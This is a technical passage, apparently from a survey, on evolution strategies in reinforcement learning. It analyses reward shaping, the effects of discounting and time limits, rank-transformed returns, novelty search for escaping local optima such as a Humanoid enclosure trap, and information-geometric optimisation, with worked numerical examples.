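*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners, one that receives shaping rewards and one that receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to all its estimates. Given the same experience, both change their estimates by the same amount at every update. This is because $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action in the next state, so it comes out of the maximum over actions and takes the place of the shaping reward. The two learners' estimates therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$. Since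 this difference is the same for all actions in a state, any rule that chooses actions by comparing their estimates behaves identically in both learners.

Shaping thus amounts to a set of initial beliefs about which states are good. ES and ARS keep no such estimates.

A good potential can greatly reduce how much an agent has to learn. Sapora and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment, if the potential equals the best achievable future reward from each state, an agent that looks only one step ahead already acts optimally. In practice, the benefit also depends on the learner's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko gave Q-learning this ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid. It learned quickly and stably with initial estimates of 0.01, but failed to converge within 100,000 steps with estimates of −1 or 1.

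Theoretical work also casts some doubt on the gain. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) analyses learners that mostly take the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. In the simplest setting, its measure of how hard exploration is depends only on the returns of policies. Shaping leaves those unchanged, which suggests that it does not make this kind of exploration more efficient. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a finding that, for such learners, how optimistic the initial estimates are compared with the potential is what matters. This may reconcile the analysis with the successes of shaping.

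In another experiment, Müller and Kudenko trained a deep version of Q-learning on Cart Pole and added a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This adds $b$ to the reward at each step, plus a compensating term on the last step, so it leaves the best policy unchanged and would have no effect on ES from a fixed start. But the Q-learner did better than without shaping when $b$ was zero or negative, and its performance was close to zero for every positive $b$ they tried. The compensating term probably explains the failure. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is about $100b$, and a learner that has not yet estimated the reward it would lose by ending the episode may learn to drop the pole.

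### Time limits, discounting and random starts

Practical training often breaks the conditions for invariance. Time limits are the easiest violation to overlook, because an episode can run out of time in an ordinary state, such as when a robot is in mid-stride. Grześ requires the potential to be zero in that state too, but only for that episode. If the programmer sets it to zero only at falls and goals, the return keeps the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, and the search favors policies partly for where the robot is at the cutoff. Salimans and colleagues used a cap on episode length that changed during training, which would also shift the cutoff.

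Locomotion rewards show how much the final potential matters. Forward velocity is the change in position during a step divided by the step's duration, so the total reward for forward progress over an episode depends only on how far the robot got. This is an undiscounted shaping reward whose potential is the robot's position and is not set to zero at the end of the episode. If the final potential were set to zero, the last step would cancel all the reward for progress, and walking a long way would earn no more than standing still.

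A mismatch in discounting does a different kind of damage. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states the rule that the shaping term must use the same discount factor as the learner's update. Someone who copies a shaping term with $\gamma=0.99$ from a Q-learning program into ES, which adds up rewards without discounting, breaks it. Even with a final potential of zero, the extra rewards then sum to

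$$-\Phi(s_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

The second term lowers the robot's return for every step it spends in a state with a positive potential, even though the designer meant to encourage those states. If the potential averages 100, an episode of 1,000 steps loses about 1,000 points. With the constant potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$, the formula gives $c(T-1)$ plus a constant, so the robot still earns a survival bonus despite the final shaping reward. Using $\gamma=1$ in the shaping term avoids the problem.

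Random starting states cause less serious problems. The term $-\Phi(s_0)$ varies between episodes, but its average is the same for all policies, as Grześ shows for a general distribution of starts, so the gradient of the smoothed objective is unchanged. Individual updates change because the two episodes in an antithetic pair start independently in the formulation of Mania and colleagues. If the starting potential has a standard deviation of 50 and is unrelated to the return, it adds noise with a standard deviation of about 71 to the difference between the pair's returns. Under a rank transform, the average update can also change, because the extra term may alter the ranking of policies.

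When starts are random, potential-based shaping can also help ES or ARS by reducing noise around the same average direction. Some starting states lead to higher returns than others, and a potential that rates them higher subtracts part of that advantage from the return. If $\Phi(s_0)$ tracks the expected return from each start closely enough, the differences in return become less noisy and the search needs fewer episodes. Starting both policies of a pair from the same state would remove the shaping term from their difference entirely, along with much of the noise from random starts.

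## What happens to an update when returns are replaced by ranks?

A rank transform changes how much each return counts in the update, whereas bonuses, offsets and shaping terms change the return itself. *Center-of-Mass Interpretation of Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes the ES update as moving $\theta$ toward the population's centre of mass, where each perturbed policy has a mass equal to its return. In this picture, a rank transform keeps the perturbed policies where they are and gives them new masses that depend only on the order of their returns. If the second-best policy scored 30, the update is the same whether the best one scored 31 or 1,000.

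### From ranks to weights

The simplest rule spaces the weights evenly. The code of estorch, a Python library, numbers the $n$ policies of a population from 0 for the lowest return to $n-1$ for the highest, and computes

$$u_i=\frac{\text{rank}_i}{n-1}-\frac12 .$$

These linear centred ranks run from −0.5 to 0.5. In an example from the documentation of lagom, another Python library, returns of 3, 14 and 1 become 0, 0.5 and −0.5. The ES update then uses $u_i$ in place of the return $R_i$, so an antithetic pair contributes in proportion to the difference between its two members' ranks.

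Implementations of the rank transform differ in small ways that seldom matter. *EA4LLM* (2025), which applies evolutionary search to language models, stretches the range to [−1, 1], doubling every step at the same learning rate. In *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026), Ackermann and Peluchetti number the policies from 1 and divide by $n$. Their weights therefore average slightly above zero, but this offset makes no difference with antithetic pairs.

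Wierstra and colleagues use a steeper rule in their natural evolution strategies. They count from the top, with $k=1$ for the best policy, and set

$$u_k=\frac{\max\left(0,\ \ln(\tfrac n2+1)-\ln k\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\ \ln(\tfrac n2+1)-\ln j\right)}-\frac1n .$$

The logarithm gives the top few policies a large share of the weight, and every policy in the lower half gets the same $-1/n$. A policy that falls at the first step therefore gets the same weight as one ranked just below the median. Wierstra and colleagues chose this formula because it is close to the one in CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of its perturbations. They want the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, so that changing the weights does not implicitly change the learning rate. The printed formula meets this condition only roughly, since the sum is about 1.12 for ten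 policies.

Truncation gives weight only to a top fraction of the population. In *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies*, Sun, Schaul and colleagues (2009) give zero weight to the lower half and let the weights in the upper half rise linearly to 1. In *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods*, Lenc, Elsen and colleagues (2019) replace $n/2$ with $n/\nu$ in the logarithmic rule to make its cutoff adjustable, though they keep $\nu=2$ in their experiments. Classical evolution strategies select the best few policies and move to their unweighted average.

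For a population of ten, the rules give these weights:

| Place | Linear centred | Logarithmic | Linear in the top half | Best three, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2nd | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 3rd | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 4th | 0.17 | −0.003 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5th | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 6th | −0.06 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10th | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

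Only the relative spacing of the values within each column matters. Rescaling a column has the same effect as changing the learning rate, and adding a constant to every value in it has no effect because the constant cancels in antithetic pairs.

### A change of direction

Suppose a policy has two parameters and is perturbed with one antithetic pair along each axis. The returns are 1,000 and 10 along the first axis, and 30 and 20 along the second.

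| Perturbation | Return | Rank | Centred rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parameter up | 1,000 | 3 | 0.50 |
| First parameter down | 10 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Second parameter up | 30 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Second parameter down | 20 | 1 | −0.17 |

The raw update is proportional to the differences in return, (990, 10), so it runs almost exactly along the first axis. The rank update is proportional to the differences in rank, (3, 1). Both raise both parameters, but the second parameter's share has grown from about 1% of the first's to a third, and the direction has turned by about 18 degrees. (Ranking only within each pair would keep nothing but the signs and give (1, 1).)

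Replacing returns with ranks can also reverse the direction of an update. Suppose that in a population of twenty policies, ten are perturbed so that some parameter moves to the left, and ten so that it moves equally far to the right. The ten on the left return 20 each. On the right, nine return 10 each and one returns 1,000.

Policies on the same side can score very differently because each perturbation changes all the parameters at once. The ten policies on the right share a value of this parameter but differ in the rest, and the policy that scored 1,000 may have a good combination of values.

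The raw returns add up to 1,090 on the right and 200 on the left, so the raw update moves right with a net weight of +890. For the rank update, number the policies from 0 to 19. The nine weak policies on the right take ranks 0 to 8, the ten on the left take 9 to 18, and the policy with 1,000 takes 19. The ranks add up to 55 on the right and 135 on the left. Dividing the difference of −80 by 19 gives about −4.2, so the rank update moves left. (The ten tied policies can take their ranks in any order, because they are all on the same side.)

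The raw update is correct for the smoothed objective here, because policies on the right average 109 and policies on the left average 20. The rank update moves left because a policy from the left beats a policy from the right in 90 of the 100 possible comparisons. Moving away from the 1,000 along this axis is undesirable if that return marks the beginning of a good gait, but desirable if it is a fluke, perhaps an exploit of the simulator.

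The successful policy still has the highest weight in the population, and its other parameters still pull the update toward it, but much less strongly than if the policy were weighted by its return.

The direction of the update can also depend on the rank rule. In this example, logarithmic weights also move the parameters left, as does an equal average of the best three policies, two of which come from the left. Keeping only the best policy moves them right. Lenc and colleagues note that this last rule corresponds to a classical evolution strategy in which the best offspring replaces its parent. Wierstra and colleagues found that the exact rank function was not crucial to performance on the problems they tried, and that even a linear one would do, but different rank functions can still move the parameters in different directions.

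These examples support part of what Mania, Guy and Recht wrote about ES, that ranks change the direction of the updates. Their own method divides by the standard deviation of the returns, which doesn't change the direction of a given update. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a similar step as typical in ES, subtracting the population's mean return and then dividing by its standard deviation. Applied to the twenty policies, this step gives a net weight of about +4.1, which is close in size to the rank update's but has the same sign as the net weight from raw returns.

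### Invariance under increasing transformations

Cubing every return in the two-parameter example changes the raw update from (990, 10) to (999,999,000, 19,000), making the second component negligible relative to the first. Taking base-10 logarithms of the original returns instead gives roughly (2, 0.18), which increases the second component's share. The rank update is (3, 1) in all three cases because neither operation changes the order of the returns.

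Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function, so that a higher return always gives a higher value. If a rank-based search runs twice with the same random numbers, once on $R$ and once on $g(R)$, it passes through the same parameters at every iteration. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) states this formally for a broad class of algorithms that use only comparisons. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) gives a geometric version, in which such an algorithm depends on a function only through its level sets, the sets of points that share a value. The algorithm uses the order of these sets but not the values themselves.

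Replacing returns with ranks removes the need to find the right scale for the reward. By contrast, according to *LM-CMA* (2015), the numerical stability of a method that estimates gradients from function values depends on how the function is scaled.

The invariance does no harm when searching for the highest point of a fixed function, since the point that maximises $F$ also maximises $F^3$. But the smoothed objective is an average, and an increasing transformation can change which policy has the best average. For the twenty policies, taking base-10 logarithms of the returns gives 12 on the right and about 13 on the left, so the raw update points left on the logarithms but right on the returns. The rank update is −4.2 in both cases, so it cannot follow both the gradient of the average return and the gradient of the average logarithm, which point in opposite directions here.

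Average return depends on the sizes of the returns, which ranks discard. Whether rank-based updates optimize some other fixed objective instead is a separate question, and the known answers involve quantiles and win probabilities.

The invariance also requires transforming the same numbers that the algorithm ranks. Programs often run each policy several times and rank the average returns. *Theoretical Analysis of Explicit Averaging and Novel Sign Averaging in Comparison-Based Search* (2024) points out that this can break the invariance when the transformation is applied to each return before averaging. Suppose policy A scores 0 and 100 in two episodes, and policy B scores 40 in both. A averages 50 and B averages 40, so A ranks higher. After taking the square root of each score, A averages 5 and B about 6.3, so B ranks higher. The paper avoids this by comparing the policies episode by episode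 and averaging the outcomes of the comparisons. A and B then win one episode each, with or without the square roots.

### Outliers and step size

Ranking limits the influence of outliers, though Salimans and colleagues write that it removes it. In the population of twenty, the policy with a return of 1,000 supplies about 78% of the total return, but its centred rank is 0.5, as far from zero as the worst policy's. Raising its return to a million would not change the update. According to Sun and colleagues, such a limit is useful because when returns fluctuate wildly, a few extreme values distort the gradient estimate, which can make the search converge too early or become numerically unstable.

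Steeper rules limit a single policy's influence less. In a population of ten, the best policy gets about 18% of the total absolute weight under linear ranks, about 29% under the logarithmic rule, and all of it under truncation to a single survivor.

A rank transform also keeps the size of the steps steady, because it assigns the same set of weights in every iteration. The spread of raw returns can change a lot during training. On Humanoid, Mania and colleagues found that it grew as the policy improved, because some perturbed copies still fell early. They report that without dividing by the standard deviation, ARS would have taken steps a thousand times larger at iteration 300 than at the start. Ackermann and Peluchetti also say that both ranks and standardised returns control the size of updates, which makes it easier to choose a learning rate.

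Using ranks has a drawback on a plateau. If the returns of a population differ by hundredths of a point, the raw update barely moves $\theta$, but the rank update takes a step of about the usual size, even if the differences are mostly noise.

Ties are the extreme case, because ranking can give equal returns different weights. Theoretical work treats equal scores as equal, but estorch's code sorts the returns and gives each policy its own rank, so the weights of tied policies depend on how the sorting routine orders them. *EA4LLM* also assigns the ranks 0 to $n-1$ after sorting. If no policy in a population reaches the goal and all of them score 0, the update from raw returns is zero, but this kind of ranking produces a step in a random direction. Giving all tied policies their average rank would prevent that.

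Ties are common when the score takes few values. Lenc and colleagues trained image classifiers with populations of 20,000 networks, each scored on 256 images. Accuracy could take only 257 values, so many networks would have to share a score. They instead used the log-likelihood of the correct labels, which varies continuously, and reported that accuracy did worse because of its coarse steps. They did not test how much of the difference came from the treatment of ties.

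Researchers usually treat both the choice of rank function and the decision to rank at all as settings to tune. Sun and colleagues explicitly describe the rank function this way. Ackermann and Peluchetti tried raw scores and ranks for each method on a set of standard test functions and kept whichever gave the better average score. This is a sensible way to pick an optimiser for a benchmark, but when a policy's returns are random, the setting can also change which of two policies the search moves towards.

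### A survival bonus acts before the ranking

Ranking comes late in the computation. The simulator pays the survival bonus at every step, the program adds up the rewards of the episode, and only then does it rank the totals. The bonus adds more to long episodes than to short ones, so it is not an increasing transformation of the return, and the invariance gives no protection against it. The three Humanoid policies compared earlier show the effect:

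| Policy | Return with a bonus of 5 | Rank | Return without the bonus | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves forward, falls at step 200 | 1,200 | 0 | 200 | 1 |
| Moves forward for 1,000 steps | 6,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 2 |

With the bonus, standing ranks above falling. The original order can't be recovered from the ranks alone, because they don't record how long each episode lasted. A designer who wants to remove the bonus has to subtract it from each return before ranking. A cap on episode length also takes effect before ranking, so the program ranks whatever return each policy had collected by the cutoff.

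Ranks change how the size of the bonus affects the update. With raw returns, each extra point of bonus per step adds 800 points to the preference for standing over falling, so the preference is 40 points with a bonus of 0.3 and 3,800 points with a bonus of 5. With ranks, these two bonuses give the same weights, because every bonus above 0.25 puts the three policies in the same order. A bonus between 0 and 0.25 has no effect. A larger population contains many different episode lengths, so its order changes gradually as the bonus grows, one pair of policies after another. When the bonus is very large, the ranking approaches an order by episode length, and the original return only decides between episodes of equal length.

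Ranks also limit how much a fall can count against a policy. Suppose again that perturbed copies of a walking policy sometimes fall at step 300, while copies of a standing policy never fall. With the bonus, a completed walk returns 6,000, a fall 1,800 and standing 5,000. If six in ten walking copies finish, walking averages 4,320, which is less than standing. But a walking copy beats a standing one in 60% of comparisons, so linear ranks favour walking. If only four in ten finish, average return and linear ranks both favour standing, although without the bonus even the copies that fall would outscore those that stand.

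A rank-based search can end up with a policy that just stands still. In experiments by Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi, this happened on most of the PyBullet robots with the ES method of Salimans and colleagues, which ranks its returns.

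## How strong is the evidence that rank transforms help a search leave local optima?

The evidence is thin. Salimans and colleagues wrote in 2017 that ranking the returns makes ES less likely to fall into local optima early in training. The claim takes up half a sentence in a passage on implementation details. They write that they found ranking useful, which suggests that they tried ES with and without it, but they report no run without ranks. Their experiments compare ES with other algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games, measure how training time falls as they add processors, and vary how often the agent acts in Pong. The paper doesn't show on which tasks they saw the effect, in how many runs, or how large it was.

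The variety of gaits that ES learned on Humanoid is weak evidence that rank transforms help a search leave local optima. Salimans and colleagues saw ES learn to walk sideways and backwards, which they never saw from TRPO, a policy gradient method, and they took this as a sign that ES explores differently. But Mania and colleagues saw a similar range of gaits from ARS, which doesn't rank-transform returns, and a robot that walks backwards may itself be stuck in a local optimum.

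A comparison across papers gives the claim better support. With the survival bonus in the reward, ARS found Humanoid policies that stand still. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) kept that bonus and trained Humanoid with a rank-based ES. The median score over ten runs was about 8,100, and standing still earns at most 5,000, so the robots were moving. However, ES also differed from ARS in its policies and optimiser, as it did in Pagliuca and colleagues' MuJoCo runs, and the reward for distance in any direction may have made the task easier. Ranks are therefore only one possible explanation, and a rank-based ES did stand still on most of the PyBullet robots.

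### How ranks could help, and how they could hurt

Suppose a population has 100 policies early in training on Humanoid, and the reward includes the survival bonus. Ninety-nine fall almost immediately and return about 100 each. The other happens to lock its joints, stays up for the whole episode and returns 5,000.

With many parameters, random perturbations are nearly perpendicular to each other, so each policy's share of the squared length of the step is its squared weight divided by the sum of all the squared weights. If the weights are raw returns minus their average, the standing policy supplies 99% of the squared length, and the update points almost directly toward it. With linear centred ranks, it supplies about 3%, and the small differences among the other 99 policies decide most of the direction, so ranking keeps the search from heading into this local optimum, at least for one step.

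Suppose the search has settled on standing still. Of 100 perturbed copies, 99 stand and return 5,000, give or take 10, while one steps forward, keeps its balance and returns 6,000. Under raw returns this copy supplies about 98% of the squared length, and under ranks it again supplies 3%. By discounting the copy that found a better return, ranking helps to keep the search in the local optimum that the same discounting helped it avoid earlier.

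A rank depends only on a policy's place in the order, so a rank rule that discounts a high-scoring dead end also discounts a high-scoring discovery. A steeper rule gives both more weight, and a flatter rule gives both less. Which effect matters more depends on how often an early high score on the task marks a dead end. Salimans and colleagues claim only that rank transforms make a search less likely to fall into local optima early, not that they help it get out.

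### Comparisons of scoring rules

Wierstra and colleagues remark that the exact function was not crucial as long as it used ranks and not raw scores, which compares rank functions only with each other. To deal with local optima, they relied on restarts, which begin the search again from a different point. On the test function they used to illustrate this, most individual runs got caught in a local optimum, even though their algorithm ranks its samples.

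Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022) compared eight scoring rules in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*. Their ES searches for a neural network that simulates an environment, not for a policy. To score a network, it trains a fresh agent inside the simulation and measures the agent's return in the real environment. The eight rules include raw scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, linear ranks, two versions of the logarithmic rule, and two rules that keep only the best member of the population.

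The remaining two rules, called "all better", compare each perturbed copy with the unperturbed network. They give no weight to copies that score worse and weight the others in proportion to their gain. If the unperturbed network scores 100 and four copies score 90, 110, 130 and 400, the version that divides by the total gain gives weights of 0, 0.03, 0.09 and 0.88. Linear ranks would give 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The "all better" rules therefore let an outlier dominate the step, which ranking prevents.

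Ferreira and colleagues report that these rules seemed to work best and that no rank rule failed completely. They also used an "all better" rule, chosen by automated tuning, in their main experiments on Cart Pole and on Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing itself up. This is weak evidence against the idea that a search needs protection from outliers.

This evidence is still weak. The comparison comes from about 3,500 trials of a tuning program that varied other settings at the same time. Ferreira and colleagues judged the result from a plot, and they note that good and bad trials lay close together. The task was a two-by-two grid world, which leaves little room for local optima, and the measure was how many iterations the search needed to solve it. The "all better" rules also differ from ranks in two ways, since they keep the size of each gain and discard every copy that does worse.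 Comparing rescaled scores with linear ranks would isolate the effect of ranking, and the list includes both, but Ferreira and colleagues draw no conclusion about which did better.

More recent work on language models has not settled the matter. *EA4LLM* trains models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from scratch with ES, and scores each perturbed copy by the average log-probability it assigns to the next token of a text. The user can choose between ranks and standardised scores. The paper says that performance is sensitive to this choice, among others, but its ablations vary only the number of text samples per iteration, from 1,000 to 7,000, and the population size, from 20 to 40. It also says that ranking is one of the techniques that make the method more practical, yet ranking is off in the default settings for its experiments. Ackermann and Peluchetti compared raw scores with ranks only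 to tune their methods.

### A trap with a known location

Conti and colleagues studied local optima more directly by building one into a second version of the Humanoid task. They placed a small three-sided enclosure a short distance in front of the robot, with the open side facing it, and rewarded only the distance travelled forward. A robot that walks straight ahead earns reward until it reaches the back wall. To earn more, it has to walk around the enclosure.

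In all ten runs of ES with ranked returns, the agent walked into the enclosure and stayed there. Each run lasted 800 iterations, with 10,000 perturbed policies per iteration.

A rank transform doesn't remove this trap because it preserves the order of the returns. Inside the enclosure, a policy that keeps moving toward the wall gets a little further forward than one that turns aside, so turning aside ranks lower unless the policy gets all the way around. Ranks can reduce the influence of a single extreme score, but this trap doesn't depend on extreme scores. If one of the 10,000 copies did get around the wall, it would rank first and contribute about 0.03% of the squared length of the step.

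Conti and colleagues then changed what the search rewards. They described each policy's behaviour by the point where the robot ends up, and kept an archive of the end points of earlier policies. The novelty of a policy is its average distance from the $k$ nearest points in the archive, with $k=10$ here. Their first method, NS-ES, puts this number where the return would stand in the ES update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}N(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i,\,A)\,\epsilon_i ,$$

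where $A$ is the archive and $N$ the novelty. Within one iteration the archive is fixed, so the average update climbs the expected novelty of the perturbed policies. Between iterations the archive grows and places that the robot has already visited become less rewarding. The search has no point at which it would settle. The program keeps the policy with the highest return seen so far and hands that over at the end, which is the only use NS-ES makes of the reward. For a fair comparison, Conti and colleagues kept the best policy from ES as well.

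NSR-ES ranks returns and novelty separately and averages the two. Ranking does a clear job here, because it puts two quantities with different units on one scale. NSRA-ES gives the two a variable weight. It starts with returns alone, shifts 5 percentage points of weight to novelty whenever 50 iterations pass without a new best return, and shifts 5 back when one appears. (The published pseudocode attaches the weight to the wrong term; the formula in the main text has it right.)

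| Method | What the search rewards | Median score without the enclosure | Median score with the enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES | return | 8,098.5 | 5.3 |
| NS-ES | novelty | 6,010.5 | 16.5 |
| NSR-ES | return and novelty equally | 6,756.9 | 31.2 |
| NSRA-ES | return, with more novelty when progress stalls | 7,923.1 | 37.1 |

The two columns use different rewards, so only scores within a column are comparable. With the enclosure, NSR-ES and NSRA-ES, which combine return and novelty, did significantly better than ES. Without the enclosure, there was no trap to avoid, and rewarding novelty lowered scores. ES beat NS-ES and NSR-ES, though its difference from NSRA-ES was not significant.

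Conti and colleagues knew where the trap was, so they could check where each run ended and count the failures. Their experiment therefore shows whether the search escaped a local optimum, which the comparisons of scoring rules do not establish. A faster solution or a higher final score on an ordinary task is weak evidence of escape, because it may come from better step sizes or less noise.

But the experiment did not include ES on raw returns in the same enclosure. We therefore know that ranks were not enough to escape, but not whether they made escape more or less likely. The trap depends on the order of the returns, so the difference might well be small. A proper test would run ES with ranks and with standardised returns from the same random seeds, match step lengths, and count how many runs end in the trap. It would also need one task in which a rare high score leads to the trap and another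 in which it leads out, since ranking should help in the first and hurt in the second.

Maintaining several policies also helped the novelty methods escape. Each of the three methods kept five policies and updated one per iteration, with more novel policies more likely to be chosen, while ES had only one policy. In some runs, a few of the five got stuck in the enclosure, which made that area less novel and pushed the others around it. Conti and colleagues left it to future work to separate the effect of novelty from that of having several policies. They did give all methods the same number of iterations, so the novelty methods divided among five policies the same number of updates that ES gave to one.

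Describing a policy by where the robot ends up also builds in knowledge of the task, because the end point distinguishes a trapped policy from one that has got around the wall. A description based on joint angles, for example, might have rewarded new ways of walking into the same enclosure.

Conti and colleagues ran a less tailored test on twelve Atari games, with five runs per game. They had seen ES get stuck early on five of the games, and NSR-ES had a higher median score than ES on all five. ES did better on six of the other seven, and every method scored zero on the last. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, ES learned to dive to the bottom and shoot fish without coming up for air, for a median score of 960. NSR-ES learned to surface and reached 2,330. Salimans and colleagues had averaged 1,390 on the same game with ES. According to Conti and colleagues, ES did not get stuck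 this way under the settings Salimans and colleagues used. Both teams ranked their returns, so the difference between their ES results came from something other than ranking.

For these games, Conti and colleagues described behaviour by the contents of the console's memory at every time step, and measured novelty by adding up the differences over the episode. Longer episodes therefore tended to count as more novel. They noticed this bias and kept it because it helped, so on Atari the novelty term partly rewarded survival.

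## Is there a fixed objective that a rank-based update climbs?

In NS-ES, a policy's novelty changes as the archive grows. A return's rank also changes during training, because the population moves with $\theta$. A return of 3,000 may rank first in an early population and last in a later one. The gradient formula for the smoothed objective therefore doesn't apply to ranks.

Whether a rank-based update climbs some other fixed function in place of the smoothed objective depends on the rank rule. If the rule gives equal weight to the best fraction of a large population, the update climbs a quantile of the return. For linear ranks, no such function generally exists. Both claims assume that a policy earns the same return every time, since random returns change what a rank measures.

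### A function that changes at every step

Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, put rank-based searches into a common mathematical form, information-geometric optimisation (IGO). It works with any smooth family of probability distributions. For ES with a fixed $\sigma$, the family consists of the Gaussians centred on $\theta$. Stated for a return to be maximised, the quantile of a policy $z$ under the current distribution is the share of the population that beats it:

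$$q_\theta(z)=\Pr_{z'\sim\mathcal N(\theta,\sigma^2I)}\big[R(z')>R(z)\big].$$

The best policy has quantile 0 and the median policy has quantile $\tfrac12$. A non-increasing selection function $w$ turns the quantile into a weight. Linear centred ranks correspond to $w(q)=\tfrac12-q$. Truncation to the best fraction $q_0$ corresponds to $w(q)=1/q_0$ for quantiles up to $q_0$ and zero beyond.

The function that the search climbs is the average weight of a population centred on $\theta'$, as judged by the population centred on the current parameters $\theta_t$:

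$$J(\theta'\mid\theta_t)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(\theta',\sigma^2I)}\big[w(q_{\theta_t}(z))\big].$$

The algorithm takes one gradient step in $\theta'$ with $\theta_t$ fixed, then sets $\theta_t$ to the new position, which changes $J$. Ollivier and colleagues explain that the weights have to stay fixed during the step because, if they moved along with $\theta'$, every population would be ranked against itself and get the same average weight, $\int_0^1 w$. The function would then be constant and its gradient zero.

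IGO uses the natural gradient, which measures the length of a step by how much the distribution changes rather than how much its parameters change. For a Gaussian with fixed $\sigma$, the natural gradient is $\sigma^2$ times the ordinary one, so ES with ranks already moves in the direction of the natural gradient.

Ollivier and colleagues also prove that the update computed from a finite population's ranks converges to the gradient of $J$ as the population grows. Wierstra and colleagues had derived their method from the average return and added ranks later as a practical fix. The convergence result provides a derivation for ranks, but it doesn't establish how large a population has to be. Ollivier and colleagues presume it has to be larger than the sizes commonly used.

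Although $J$ changes at every step, the average update at a given $\theta$ is always the same. *Convergence of the Continuous Time Trajectories of Isotropic Evolution Strategies* (2012) makes this point about the corresponding differential equation, whose right-hand side does not depend on time. The average update therefore defines a fixed vector field on parameter space, and we can ask whether that field is the gradient of some function.

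### Why climbing $J$ need not be progress

Akimoto and Ollivier (2013), in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, point out that a step can raise $J$ and so can the reverse step. For example, suppose a policy gets a weight of 2 if fewer than 10% of the current population beat it, 1 if between 10% and 50% do, and 0 otherwise. Any population ranked against itself then has an average weight of 0.6.

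In population A, all returns are close to 50. In population B, 40% of the returns are close to 100 and 60% are close to 0. When ranked against A, the good policies in B score 2 and the bad ones score 0, for an average of 0.8, so moving from A to B looks like an improvement. When ranked against B, every policy in A ranks below 40% of B and scores 1, so moving back to A also looks like an improvement.

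Linear weights rule out this kind of reversal. A policy from A beats a policy from B 60% of the time, so A looks better from both sides. But linear weights still allow a cycle of three. Let each population consist of three equal groups with these returns:

| Population | Returns | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | B, in 5 of 9 comparisons |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | C, in 5 of 9 comparisons |
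| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | A, in 5 of 9 comparisons |

A search that compared only these three populations could cycle through them forever and raise $J$ at every step. The table proves that "wins more often than it loses" cannot always be turned into a score, because three numbers cannot form a cycle in which each is greater than the next. It doesn't prove that ES with ranks cycles, since real updates take small steps and don't jump between distant populations.

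### Truncation improves a quantile

Under certain conditions, truncation makes cycles impossible. Akimoto and Ollivier prove that, under these conditions, a step never lowers the return at the rule's cutoff. If the rule keeps the best 10%, for example, the return that separates the top 10% from the rest goes up or stays the same.

Let $m$ be the cutoff return in the current population. Truncation gives a weight of $1/q_0$ to policies that reach $m$ and zero to the others, so $J(\theta'\mid\theta_t)$ is the probability that a policy sampled at $\theta'$ reaches $m$, divided by $q_0$. $J$ equals 1 at $\theta'=\theta_t$. If $J$ rises above 1, more than a fraction $q_0$ of the new population reaches the old cutoff, so the new cutoff is at least as high.

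The second part shows that the update really does raise $J$ above 1, even with a large step. For a Gaussian with fixed $\sigma$ this takes one line. Let $\bar d$ be the average displacement of the selected policies from $\theta_t$, and let the update move $\theta$ by $s\,\bar d$, so that $s=1$ means jumping all the way to their average. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which gives

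$$\ln J(\theta_t+s\bar d\mid\theta_t)\ \ge\ \frac{s(2-s)}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert\bar d\rVert^2 .$$

The right-hand side is positive for any $s$ between 0 and 2, unless $\bar d$ is zero. Akimoto and Ollivier's theorem covers only steps up to 1, but it holds for a much wider class of distributions. Neither limit depends on the return function, whereas the safe step size for ordinary gradient ascent depends on how sharply the function curves.

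The theorem requires truncation with equal weights, an infinite population, and distributions that form an exponential family (a class that includes the Gaussians). The algorithm must also take its natural gradient step in the family's expectation parameters, which for a Gaussian are its mean and second moment. Akimoto and Ollivier relax some of these conditions. They show that the quantile still improves for the part of CMA-ES that uses only the current population, even though CMA-ES updates the mean and covariance separately and with different step sizes.

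| Method | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|
| Fixed $\sigma$, move toward the average of the best fraction | Yes, in the limit of large populations |
| Pure rank-μ CMA-ES with equal weights for the best fraction | Yes, in the same limit |
| Cross-entropy method, which refits a Gaussian to the best fraction at each step | Yes, in the same limit |
| ES with linear centred ranks | No |
| Natural evolution strategies with logarithmic weights | No |

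Adam falls outside the theorem too, because it rescales each parameter separately.

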